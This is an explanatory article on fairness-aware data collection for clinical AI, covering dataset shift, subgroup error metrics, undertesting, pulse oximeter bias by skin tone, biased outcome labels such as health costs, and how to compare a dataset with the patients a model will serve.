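# Fairness-aware data collection and correction of dataset shift in clinical AI

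## Why a clinical model can be fair in training and unfair in use

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates the chance that a patient has a disease or will suffer some event later. Its inputs may be a few facts such as age and blood pressure, an X-ray, or most of a patient's electronic record. Hospitals use these models to decide whom to scan or treat and whom to watch for sepsis, the body's life-threatening response to infection. A model that works less well for some patients therefore affects who gets care.

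A clinical model that is fair at the hospital where it was built may be unfair elsewhere. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Stanford to recognise images with no abnormalities. The dangerous error is to label a sick patient healthy. On Stanford images, the rate of this error differed by 0.1 percentage points between women and men. When the team tested the same network on images from a Boston hospital, the gap was 3.2 points, because the error rate was 3.9 points higher than at Stanford for women but only 0.8 points higher for men. The team examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a demographic attribute, and in five of them the networks that were fairer at the hospital where they were trained tended to be less fair elsewhere.

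### How developers train and test a model

A clinical model is trained on past records whose outcomes are known. In each record, X is the set of features (such as age, laboratory values or image pixels), Y is the label (whether the patient had the disease), and A is the patient's subgroup, defined by one attribute, such as sex, or several, such as age and sex. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize its average error over all the records. Each record usually has equal weight in that average, so a group that supplies a tenth of the records gets a tenth of the weight.

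The developers then need to test the model on patients who were not in the training data. They often do this by setting aside a random 20% or 30% of the records before training. Many papers call the two parts independent, but *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) calls this a misnomer because both come from the same source. A random split can reveal overfitting, where a model has memorised quirks of individual records, but not problems caused by what the two parts share, such as the hospitals, scanners, mix of patients and habits of the clinicians who wrote the labels.

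*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a hip fracture model that learned from 17,587 hip X-rays and scored an AUROC of 0.78 on a random test set. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When researchers compared fractured and unfractured hips only among patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on the scanner and on how urgently the doctor had ordered the image, it fell to 0.52. The model had relied heavily on the patient's circumstances and the hospital's routines, which raised its score on the random test set.

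Models tend to perform worse in external validation, which tests them on patients from another place or time. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median AUROC was 0.76 in the data used to develop them and 0.64 in new data. About a third of that drop arose because the new patients were more alike, which makes high and low risks harder to tell apart. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviews 171 studies of medical AI already in clinical use. The AI models' accuracy averaged 82.9% in the city or country where they were developed and 74.1% outside it, while human practitioners scored 77.3% and 76.3%. The review compares results from different studies and does not track the same models across places, so part of the nine-point drop may reflect differences between the models.

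### Measures of performance and fairness

Most of the other measures are calculated by counting patients. Suppose a model flags every patient whose estimated risk exceeds some threshold. Among 1,000 older patients, 200 have the disease, and the model flags 160 of them. Among 1,000 younger patients, 50 have the disease, and the model flags 40 of them. The model's sensitivity, or true positive rate, is the share of sick patients it flags, which is 80% in both groups. Its false negative rate is the share of sick patients it misses, which is 20% in both groups. The model also flags 80 of the 800 healthy older patients and 95 of the 950 healthy younger ones, so its false positive rate, the share of healthy patients it flags, is 10% in both groups.

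Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. It is 67% among the older patients (160 of 240) and 30% among the younger (40 of 135). The error rates are identical in the two groups, but positive predictive value differs because the disease is rarer among the younger patients.

A model is well calibrated when its estimated risks match what happens. Of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should turn out to have the disease. A model can lose calibration while its AUROC holds steady. Van Calster and colleagues describe how this happened in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011 with EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. At the start, it predicted 5.6% mortality against an actual 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6% against an actual 2.8%, overstating the risk almost threefold. Its AUROC stayed between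 0.79 and 0.85, so it still ranked patients well by risk.

Two common fairness criteria are demographic parity, which requires the model to flag the same share of each subgroup, and equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across subgroups. In the example above, the model satisfies equalized odds exactly but fails demographic parity, since it flags 24% of older patients and 13.5% of younger ones. Equalizing those shares would mean leaving more sick older patients unflagged or flagging more healthy younger ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare*, similarly warn that equal flagging rates for kidney failure could deprive Black patients of diagnoses they need.

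*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that when disease rates differ between subgroups, a model that predicts as accurately as possible for each one will be calibrated in each but will generally have unequal error rates, which violates equalized odds. A gap in error rates is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself prove that the model is at fault.

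Nor do equal error rates mean equal benefit. With the same 20% false negative rate, the model above misses 40 older patients and 10 younger ones. Doctors often summarise the good that a model does as its net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) ÷ number of patients

Here w = t/(1 − t), where t is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If t is 15%, a false alarm cancels out about 0.18 of a true detection, and the net benefit is 146 per 1,000 older patients and 23 per 1,000 younger ones. The model has the same error rates in both groups, but older patients gain about six times as much from it and still have more untreated disease.

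*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) accounts for that starting disadvantage. Its measure takes the share of a subgroup that is free of the disease and adds the model's net benefit, scaled by how well the treatment works. The researchers tested it on a diabetes model built from the records of 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British research database. On a scale where 10,000 would mean a group with no burden from the disease, white participants scored 9,801 and Asian participants 9,380 before any programme. With the model, the scores rose to 9,808 and 9,435, which narrowed the gap by 48. Offering the programme to a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25, but only by making both groups worse off through needless treatment. Critics call this levelling down, and it is a good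 reason to look at what each subgroup gains as well as the gap between them.

### Dataset shift and its kinds

P(X, Y, A) is how often each combination of features X, label Y and subgroup A occurs. The training distribution is P(X, Y, A) in the records a model learned from, and the deployment distribution is P(X, Y, A) among the patients a hospital will use the model on. Dataset shift is any difference between the two distributions.

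Subpopulation shift is a change in the subgroup proportions, P(A), while the distribution within each subgroup, P(X, Y | A), stays the same. It happens, for example, when a model trained at a hospital where one in ten patients belongs to an ethnic minority is used at a hospital where three in ten do, and each group's patients are otherwise alike at the two hospitals.

In the strict sense, covariate shift means that the distribution of features, P(X), changes while the risk that goes with given features, P(Y | X), does not, as when a model built on younger adults is used on older ones. Many authors also use the name for a change of scanner, which they call acquisition shift too, but the same patient produces different data on different machines, so the relation between features and disease may change. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues,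 2026) illustrates the danger with an invented sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Its owners see that the inputs differ and try importance weighting, which counts some training records more than others so that the data resemble the new patients. This doesn't help because the second hospital uses different monitors, and the measurements needed to be calibrated instead.

Prevalence shift is a change in how common a disease is, overall or within a subgroup. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres.

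A change in labelling practice changes what a label means, even if the patients stay the same. When doctors moved from the Sepsis-2 definition, based on inflammation, to Sepsis-3, based on failing organs, different patients counted as septic. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three current definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. The share with sepsis was 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2%, and the AUROC of one unchanged model was 0.89, 0.85 or 0.94, respectively. A difference between a hospital's own result and a published one may therefore reflect different definitions of sepsis.

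Moving a model between hospitals usually changes several parts of the data at once, such as demographics, disease rates and images. This is called a compound shift, and Butler and colleagues judge it more common than not in healthcare. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) found a compound shift behind a sharp increase in a dermatology model's accuracy gap between age groups when the model was moved to another country.

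### A model for a region where 30% of patients are in group B

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a risk model on 10,000 records, 9,000 from patients in group A and 1,000 from patients in group B. The model is wrong about 10% of patients in A and 20% of patients in B. A regional health service where 30% of patients are in group B wants to use the model.

On data with the training mix, the average error is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%. In the region it is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%. This is pure subpopulation shift, because the model and its error rate in each group are unchanged. The average error rises by only two points, but B's share of the errors rises much more. Of every 10,000 patients in the training mix, 1,100 receive a wrong prediction, and 200 of them are in B. In the region, 1,300 do, and 600 of them are in B.

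The average error is also of little help in finding the cause. It would also be 13% if the mix had stayed at nine to one and the error rate in B had doubled to 40%, perhaps because the clinics that serve group B had bought new scanners. Telling the two explanations apart requires error rates for each group, and a random test set may hold too few patients to estimate them reliably. If the developer sets aside a fifth of the records, 200 come from B. If one in ten of those patients is sick, the sensitivity for group B is estimated from only 20 people, and a measured value of 80% is compatible with a true value from about 58% to 92%.

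### Three faults that call for different remedies

If the 20% error rate in group B is real, the model may have had too few records from B to learn from, the records about B may be wrong, or patients in the region may differ from those in the training data. A remedy for one of these causes can be useless for another.

A shortage of records matters most when illness presents differently in the smaller group. In *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, Kumar and Rose (2026) simulated training sets of 5,000 patients in two groups, with 1,000 runs for each setting. They gave the smaller group more weight by counting its records more heavily, repeating them or adding synthetic ones. Where the features predicted the outcome differently in the two groups, most of these methods raised the AUROC for the underrepresented group. Where the relation was the same in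 both, the extra weight only added noise. The same model is then best for both groups, so the larger group's records help the model predict outcomes in either one. It is therefore worth checking whether B's patients differ from A's in a way the model has to learn before paying for more records from B.

Label bias is harder to correct, because collecting more records with the same errors reinforces the model's mistake. It arises when recorded outcomes misstate the true condition more in one subgroup than in another, as with the American algorithm that used health costs as a stand-in for illness. Suppose doctors in the running example recognise only 75 of every 100 sick patients in B. A model that reproduces their diagnoses perfectly has a sensitivity of 100% in B on the test set, but it detects only 75% of the patients who are actually sick. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation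 of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) distinguishes label bias from differences in patient mix or disease rates, which can leave the link between image and disease intact in every subgroup. If the labels are wrong for some subgroups, the model learns a false link. The remedy is better labels or a better choice of outcome.

Faulty records can also make a model seem to perform better than it does. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* describes a model of long-term opioid use after surgery that performed markedly better in Black patients, who made up less than 5% of the sample, than in White patients. The difference shrank when the researchers compared patients with similar characteristics, and a second model showed the same pattern. The paper tentatively attributes this pattern to biases in how the data arose, so a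 high score in a small group is weak evidence that a model works well for that group.

Training records may also be plentiful and correct but come from a different place than the one where the model is used. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed one widely used sepsis model at four American health systems, where between 2.2% and 7.1% of hospital visits involved sepsis. To catch 60% of the cases, one system had to set its alarm at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. A hospital that needed the lower threshold but used the higher one could miss many patients whom the model had ranked correctly. It would need its own threshold or a recalibrated model, and more records from the original hospital would not help. Some differences between subgroups are also real. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) points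 to biological differences that change how a disease looks on an image, and a model may rightly use them.

Identifying which fault is present often requires finding out how the records were produced, because the figures alone are not enough. A lower recorded disease rate in group B could mean that B is healthier or that its patients rarely reach a specialist. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) makes the general point that opposing causal accounts can fit the same dataset equally well, and that one account may justify a correction that the other rules out.

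A developer or hospital first traces the data generating process, the chain of events from access to care to labelling that determines what ends up in a dataset. It then compares the records with the patients the model is intended for and tests which parts of the distribution have shifted. Using these findings, the team can decide what data to collect, correct statistically for what it cannot collect, and check the result on local patients before release.

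## How care, measurement and labelling bias a clinical dataset

The data generating process starts when a patient reaches a clinic. A doctor then decides which tests to order, a device takes measurements, a person or program turns the results into a label, and researchers decide whether to keep the record. Each step can affect subgroups differently, and the finished dataset often doesn't show these differences in treatment or measurement.

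### Reaching care

In the running example, group B supplies 10% of the training records but 30% of the region's patients. If the records had come from the region itself, a patient in B would have been about a quarter as likely as a patient in A to appear in them. Missing patients make the sample of B smaller, and they also distort its disease rate if illness affects who is missing, as it often does. For example, if 100 of 1,000 people in B are ill, and half of the ill but only a quarter of the healthy reach a clinic, the clinic sees 50 ill people and 225 healthy ones. The disease then seems to affect 18% of the group, when the true figure is 10%.

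To be included in a dataset, patients also need to live near a hospital whose data researchers use. *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (2020), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, describes a survey of more than 70 studies that used American patients' data to train diagnostic algorithms. The data came overwhelmingly from California, Massachusetts and New York, with little or nothing from the other 47 states. However, California and New York have large and varied populations, so the survey does not establish that any particular group was missing, or that any algorithm failed in the other states.

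In *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, Obra, Singh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 690 clinical decision instruments, the scores and checklists that doctors use to diagnose patients or predict how they will fare. In the studies behind these instruments, 73% of participants were White and 55% were male. Compared with the American population, White people were over-represented and Latino people under-represented. Some of this imbalance is legitimate, since an instrument for prostate cancer needs men. The reviewers call their findings signs of potential bias because they did not test whether the instruments work less well for any group.

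One example is the Kruis score for irritable bowel syndrome. Its developers enrolled more women than men, which fits Western countries, where the condition is more common in women. In Asia it is equally common in both sexes, so a sample that suits a clinic in Germany may give misleading results in Korea.

Data from Africa are scarcer. Tapera and Mgutshini (2026), in *Between the hype and harm*, reviewed 23 publications on health AI in Sub-Saharan Africa and reported that developers still train many systems mainly on data from high-income countries. Because only four of the publications were empirical studies, the review is better evidence that African patients are missing from the data than of how much less accurate the systems are for them as a result.

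### Being tested

Sick patients who reach a hospital still need a test before anyone records their illness. Suppose that 10% of patients in both groups are ill, that doctors test 80% of group A and 40% of group B regardless of who is ill, and that the hospital records untested patients as healthy. Even with a perfect test, the recorded prevalence is 0.8 × 10% = 8% in A and 0.4 × 10% = 4% in B. In the running example's 10,000 records, 180 of the 900 ill patients in A and 60 of the 100 in B are labelled healthy. A model that can tell the groups apart will predict half as much risk for B's patients as for A's, though the true risks are equal.

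Doctors normally test people who look ill, so they miss fewer cases. In general, recorded prevalence equals true prevalence multiplied by the share of ill patients who get the test. Errors from different steps can also hide each other. If 18% of the B patients who reach a clinic are ill, as in the earlier example, and doctors test 40% of those ill patients, the recorded prevalence is 7%, which is close enough to A's 8% that the totals look normal.

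Developers commonly label untested patients as healthy. Many sepsis models, for instance, take their labels from laboratory results, so a patient without those results cannot count as septic. Developers accept this because a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to the few who get tested. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) shows when such labels make a model perform unequally across groups. It defines disparate censorship as any difference in testing rates between groups, and undertesting as a lower chance of being tested at the same level of risk. A healthier group may need fewer tests, so disparate censorship does not prove undertesting.

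Undertesting a group does not always create a gap in AUROC between groups. If both groups have the same features and the same relation between features and disease, the model cannot distinguish them and performs equally well or badly on both. In simulations where one group had higher risk, the gap grew as doctors tested that group less, because that group contained most of the ill patients. When doctors undertested the lower-risk group, the gap never exceeded 0.01, even as they missed nearly all of its ill patients. The well-tested group still supplied most of the cases the model learned from.

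Gaps also appeared when the disease presented differently in the two groups and the doctors' rule for testing did not fit both. For example, if doctors order heart tests mainly for crushing chest pain, they will miss women whose heart attacks cause other symptoms, and a model trained on the test results will rank those women's risk too low.

These results concern ranking only. In the arithmetic above, a model could rank B's patients perfectly and still put every risk at 40% of its true value, so a hospital that treats everyone above a fixed threshold would treat too few of B's patients. Chang and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which a model that underestimates a group's risk gives doctors a reason to order fewer tests, and the next dataset contains even fewer of that group's cases.

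The differences that researchers have measured are much smaller than 80% against 40%. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared Black and White emergency patients at teaching hospitals in Boston and Ann Arbor. They paired visits by age, sex, main complaint and triage score, which is a nurse's rating of urgency. The results for Boston were:

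| Test | White patients tested | Black patients tested |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count, before pairing | 69.6% | 60.5% |
| Complete blood count, after pairing | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Blood culture, after pairing | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin (a sign of heart damage), after pairing | 17.2% | 19.3% |

The pattern was the same in Ann Arbor. Most of the gap in blood counts therefore reflected differences in age, complaint and urgency, and for troponin the remaining gap was in the opposite direction. The study's data cannot show which group received the right number of tests. If ill patients were as likely as everyone else to have a blood culture taken, the remaining gap would lower the recorded rate of bloodstream infection in Black patients by about 8% of its value. That is enough to distort a model slightly, but it would not explain a twofold difference in recorded disease.

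An analyst can check for undertesting only if the dataset distinguishes a negative test from no test. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (2026) uses the term "clinical state erasure" for the loss of such distinctions as information moves from bedside charts into publications and databases. Recording "not tested" as a separate value takes little effort during collection, but nobody can reliably reconstruct that information later.

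### Being measured

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates how much oxygen the blood carries from how much light passes through at one red and one infrared wavelength. Analysing blood taken from an artery is more accurate. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units. They tested five fingertip models that the National Health Service had given to people with covid-19 to use at home, and collected 11,018 pairs of readings. They measured skin colour with a spectrophotometer, whereas many earlier studies had used ethnicity as a stand-in.

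At the same true oxygen level, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on average for patients with dark skin than for patients with light skin. Even a small difference matters because doctors and patients act on thresholds. The health service told people at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below, so a patient whose oximeter shows 95% instead of 94% gets no warning. When the true level was 92% or lower, the share of readings above 94%, which would have falsely reassured the patient, ranged across the five models from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin.

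All five devices overstated low oxygen levels and understated high ones. At high levels, the upward shift in readings for darker skin therefore brought them closer to the truth and caused fewer false alarms. The usual summary of an oximeter's accuracy, which combines systematic and random error over all readings, did not vary consistently with skin tone. Martin and colleagues caution that critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, and that the results may not apply to the more sophisticated oximeters in hospitals.

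If a clinical model uses oximeter readings as a feature, this error makes darker-skinned patients appear healthier than they are. The label is wrong too if it is defined as an oximeter reading below 92%. Subtracting a fixed amount for each group would not correct the records, because the error depends on the model of oximeter and on the true oxygen level.

The remedy for skin-colour bias in pulse oximeters depends on its cause. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (Were, 2025) attributes the bias largely to developers calibrating the devices on mostly White patients, which suggests a need for more varied calibration data. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) instead attributes it to the light source. Commercial oximeters emit a range of wavelengths, and the paper's calculations suggest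 that single-wavelength light could minimise the bias. A small clinical study, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, supports this, as its laser prototype gave almost the same readings for dark and light skin. American regulators have not approved the prototype for clinical use.

Standards for testing pulse oximeters still allow accuracy to differ by skin tone. When Martin and colleagues published in January 2026, the international standard, then under revision, required observations from only ten people and had no requirement about skin tone. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends at least 150 participants with a range of skin tones. But it would allow a difference of 1.5 percentage points between light and dark skin, as large as the largest difference found in the English study.

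### Being labelled

Developers rarely have a direct record of what they want to predict, so they substitute a related quantity that the hospital does record. The best-known case where this failed is an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs but trained the algorithm to predict the cost of care.

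*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared how ill Black and White patients were when the algorithm gave them the same risk score, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically for the programme, and the hospital referred those above the 55th to their own doctor, who considered whether to enrol them. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients, with averages of 4.8 and 3.8.

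The disparity arose because the label was the cost of care. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). They also had nearly twice as many emergency visits and fewer outpatient appointments. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the lower spending at a given level of illness to unequal access to care. An algorithm could therefore predict cost accurately for everyone and still underestimate how ill Black patients were. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

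Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined cost with the number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure. NIHCM's *Research Insights* explains that the researchers judged alternative labels by how much each reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score. The larger dataset did not remove the bias because it recorded the same costs. A tool called AEquity, which examines how a model learns from each subgroup's data, can help flag a biased label like cost before deployment.

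An accurate label can also mislead a model when the outcome it records depends on the care patients received. Zhang, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024), in *A data-centric perspective to fair machine learning for healthcare*, cite a model of deaths from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as lower risk than patients without it. The deaths were recorded correctly, but fewer patients with asthma died because they had received more care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive.

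### Surviving exclusions and consent

Some patients drop out of a dataset after entering it. Obra and colleagues found that 177 of the 690 instruments, or 26%, used an outcome that required follow-up. For 70 of these, researchers had to contact at least some patients by telephone or see them in person, which is harder when patients lack transport or a stable phone number, or speak another language. When contact failed, the developers of the Canadian CT Head Rule, which helps doctors decide who needs a brain scan after a head injury, excluded the patient, which removes hard-to-reach people from the data. Other developers filled in an assumed result, which can give these patients the wrong label.

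Fairness analyses also lose patients, because each patient's group must be known. The study of emergency testing excluded patients whose race was unknown. The Boston hospital also recorded "Hispanic/Latino" as a separate race, so the researchers could not include Black or White Hispanic patients there. According to Were, race and ethnicity are more often wrong for non-White patients in American administrative databases, and the share of missing entries can vary widely between groups. Wrong entries can make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. If a fifth of the patients listed under B in the running example really belonged to A, the measured error rate in B would be 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%, instead of 20%.

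Asking for consent can further skew a study's sample, because groups may agree at different rates and people who refuse may differ in health from those who agree. Researchers can try to counter this. The English oximeter team, for example, deliberately recruited more patients with darker skin and held focus groups beforehand on how to approach patients and their families. Of the participants whose ethnicity was known, 31% were White, 31% Asian and 24% Black.

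### Three causal mechanisms

Charles Jones and Ben Glocker, in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, sort these problems by cause. They divide a medical image into the features that the disease produces, X_Z, and the features that reveal the patient's subgroup, X_A, such as skin colour or the traces of a particular hospital's scanner. In an unbiased dataset, the subgroup features add nothing to what the disease features already predict about the label Y:

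P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

The equality fails if the subgroup affects how the disease looks, how common it is or how people label it. *No Fair Lunch*, an earlier paper by Jones, Glocker and others, illustrates each mechanism with one example that a model should learn from and one that it should not.

**Presentation disparity** occurs when the same disease looks different in different subgroups. Breast cancer appears differently in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density, and a good model should account for this. Differences in care can also cause presentation disparity. If doctors in one district refer patients for ultrasound later than doctors in another, the disease looks more advanced in the first district, and a model may learn to associate that district's scanner with advanced disease. This association becomes misleading if the referral policy changes.

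**Prevalence disparity** means that the disease is more common in one subgroup's records than in another's. Alzheimer's disease really is more common in older people, so a model that reads brain scans should use signs of age. But in a skin clinic, cancer rates may differ between racial groups because one group has trouble getting appointments. A model trained on the clinic's images would then misjudge risk in a screening programme that reached everybody.

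**Annotation disparity** occurs when people or programs label similar patients differently. Some differences are reasonable, such as when doctors consider age in deciding whether a bone scan shows osteoporosis or something else. But if a language model labels chest X-rays from radiologists' reports and is more accurate in English than in Spanish, patients at Spanish-speaking hospitals will get more wrong labels. An image model can then learn to link those hospitals' scanners to the errors.

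The data alone cannot show which explanation in each pair is right. In the testing example, the prevalences of 8% and 4% could mean that B's patients are healthier or that doctors test them half as often. More records from the same hospital would only make the two figures more precise. To tell the explanations apart, the hospital would need a different kind of data, such as test results from a random sample of the patients whom doctors had not tested.

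As a rule of thumb, Jones and his co-authors suggest imagining an unbiased setting for the model and asking whether the difference would still be there. Undertesting may well continue at the hospital that installs the model, but that does not make it fair, so someone must still judge which differences in care are acceptable. For this they recommend involving a medical ethicist. Real datasets also tend to mix several mechanisms. When the paper appeared in 2023, Jones and his co-authors knew of no method for images that could preserve the fair differences while removing the unfair ones.

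The classification still helps in choosing a remedy. Targeted collection can correct an unfair difference in prevalence, for example by finding the patients who could not get an appointment. According to the paper, unfair presentation probably has no general correction apart from better data. For unfair annotation, the paper recommends relabelling the records by one consistent policy, because statistical corrections depend on strong assumptions about who received the wrong labels.

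### When wrong labels do the most harm

Wrong labels for one group do not always make predictions for that group worse. Jones and Glocker studied when they do, using eleven combinations of an image dataset and a patient attribute, such as chest X-rays and sex. In each training set, they relabelled a random 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. They trained ten models on the corrupted labels and ten on the original labels, then tested all of them against correct labels.

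They also measured how easily a model could recognise the group from the image, which they call subgroup separability. The AUROC ranged from 0.64, for sex in photographs of the retina, to 0.99, for sex in chest X-rays. For race in chest X-rays, it was about 0.94 to 0.95. Where separability was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, accuracy for the mislabelled group tended to fall as separability rose, while accuracy for the other group mostly did not fall.

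The explanation follows from the law of total probability:

P(Y | X) = Σₐ P(Y | X, A = a) × P(A = a | X)

The model's prediction for an image is an average of what it would predict for each group, weighted by how likely the image is to come from that group. If the image clearly identifies the group, one weight is close to 1, and the model can learn a separate rule for each group, including the label errors in the mislabelled group. If the image contains no information about the group, the weights are the groups' shares of the dataset, and the model applies the same blended rule to every group.

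Suppose two patients, one from group A and one from group B, look alike and have the same true risk of 10%. The hospital's labels understate that risk, putting it at 8% in A and 4% in B. A model that recognises the groups predicts 8% for the patient in A and 4% for the patient in B. If 90% of the records come from A, a model that cannot tell the groups apart predicts 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 4% = 7.6% for both. A's better labels make the prediction much more accurate for the patient in B and slightly less accurate for the patient in A. The benefit to B depends on B being a small part of the data. If half the records came from B, the model would predict 6% for both patients.

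The explanation is sound, but the experiment supports it less than the neat cut-off at 0.9 suggests. Every combination above 0.9 involved chest X-rays and every one below it involved skin or retinal images, so the type of image or the size of the dataset may explain part of the difference. The researchers also mislabelled patients at random. But doctors tend to miss cases in particular kinds of patients, such as those with unusual symptoms, and a model may then fail on those patients even if it cannot recognise their group.

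A developer can measure how separable the subgroups are by training a second model to predict the subgroup from the same inputs. If that model is accurate, errors in one group's labels are likely to carry over into the predictions for that group, so the developer should check those labels first. Hiding the group from the model instead of checking the labels can remove information that the model legitimately needs.

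### What to look for at each step

The table below lists what a developer or reviewer can check at each step. "More data of the same kind" means more records from the same hospitals, collected, measured and labelled in the same way.

| Step | Bias it can add | Visible sign | Would more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching care | Too few patients from a subgroup, or only its sickest | The subgroup's share of records is far below its share of the local population, or its disease is more advanced at first visit | Yes, if the subgroup is merely small in the data; no, if illness affects who is missing |
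| Being tested | Ill patients recorded as healthy | Testing rates differ between patients of similar age, complaint and urgency | No; test a random sample of the untested |
| Being measured | Readings that are too high or too low in one subgroup | The gap between the device and a reference test varies by subgroup | No; use a better device or collect paired reference readings |
| Choosing the outcome | A stand-in, such as cost, that understates one subgroup's illness | At the same score, one subgroup is sicker on an independent measure | No; choose another outcome |
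| Assigning labels | More labelling errors in one subgroup | Expert review of a random sample changes one subgroup's labels more often | No; relabel by one consistent policy |
| Exclusions and consent | Loss of patients who are hard to reach, decline to take part or have no recorded race | The share of patients lost at each stage differs by subgroup | No, while the same rules apply; change the follow-up, recruitment or exclusion rules |

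## Comparing the dataset with the patients the model will serve

A developer can tell who is missing from a dataset only by comparing it with another population, and so has to start by writing down which patients the model is for.

### Describing the intended patients

A usable description of the patients covers who they are, where they receive care, when in their care the model will run, and which equipment will supply its inputs. In the running example, the regional health service might specify adults aged 40 or over who come to one of the region's clinics with chest pain and are assessed on arrival, before any blood test, using the clinics' current heart monitors. A mismatch with any part of this description can make training records unsuitable. If the developer's 10,000 records come from patients already admitted to hospital, those patients are probably sicker than clinic visitors, and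 their records contain laboratory results that a clinic doctor would not yet have.

Leaving out the setting or the equipment can make a system less usable in practice. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, describe Google Health's system for detecting diabetic eye disease. It was highly accurate on past data but less usable in clinics, because nobody had tested it under the conditions in which staff take the photographs or at the pace they work.

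### Choosing a benchmark

A census is the easiest benchmark to find, and it suits a model that will run on the whole population, such as one that decides which adults to invite for screening. It is often wrong for a model that will run on patients with a particular disease, because groups differ in how often they fall ill. Suppose group B makes up 20% of a region's residents and group A the rest, and each year 12% of B and 7% of A come to a clinic with chest pain. Of every 100,000 residents, 2,400 people from B and 5,600 from A become patients, so B supplies 30% of them. A dataset with 20% of its records from B would match the census but have a third fewer records from B than it should.

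*An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery* estimates that Black patients make up 22.9% of Americans with primary open-angle glaucoma, a common form of the disease. Black people are about 13% of the American population. A glaucoma dataset in which 13% of patients are Black would match the census, but it would include only 57% as many Black patients as a dataset of the same size that matched the patient population.

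Researchers who study drug trials have a standard way to build a benchmark for a disease. *Participation of Older Adults in Clinical Trials for New Drug Applications* multiplies the disease rate in each age group by the number of people of that age in the census, then divides by the total number of patients to get each group's share. The disease rates are not always available, as *Prevalence and proportion by age and sex of chronic health conditions* points out, and they count only diagnosed cases. The glaucoma estimate, for instance, comes from Medicare and Medicaid claims. *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs* warns that if women see doctors more often than men, a disease may appear more common in women than it is, and a trial can then match a distorted benchmark.

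A disease registry is also limited because it lists only people with the disease. This suits a model that predicts how patients with a known cancer will fare, but a diagnostic model also runs on people who turn out not to have the disease, and its false alarms occur among them.

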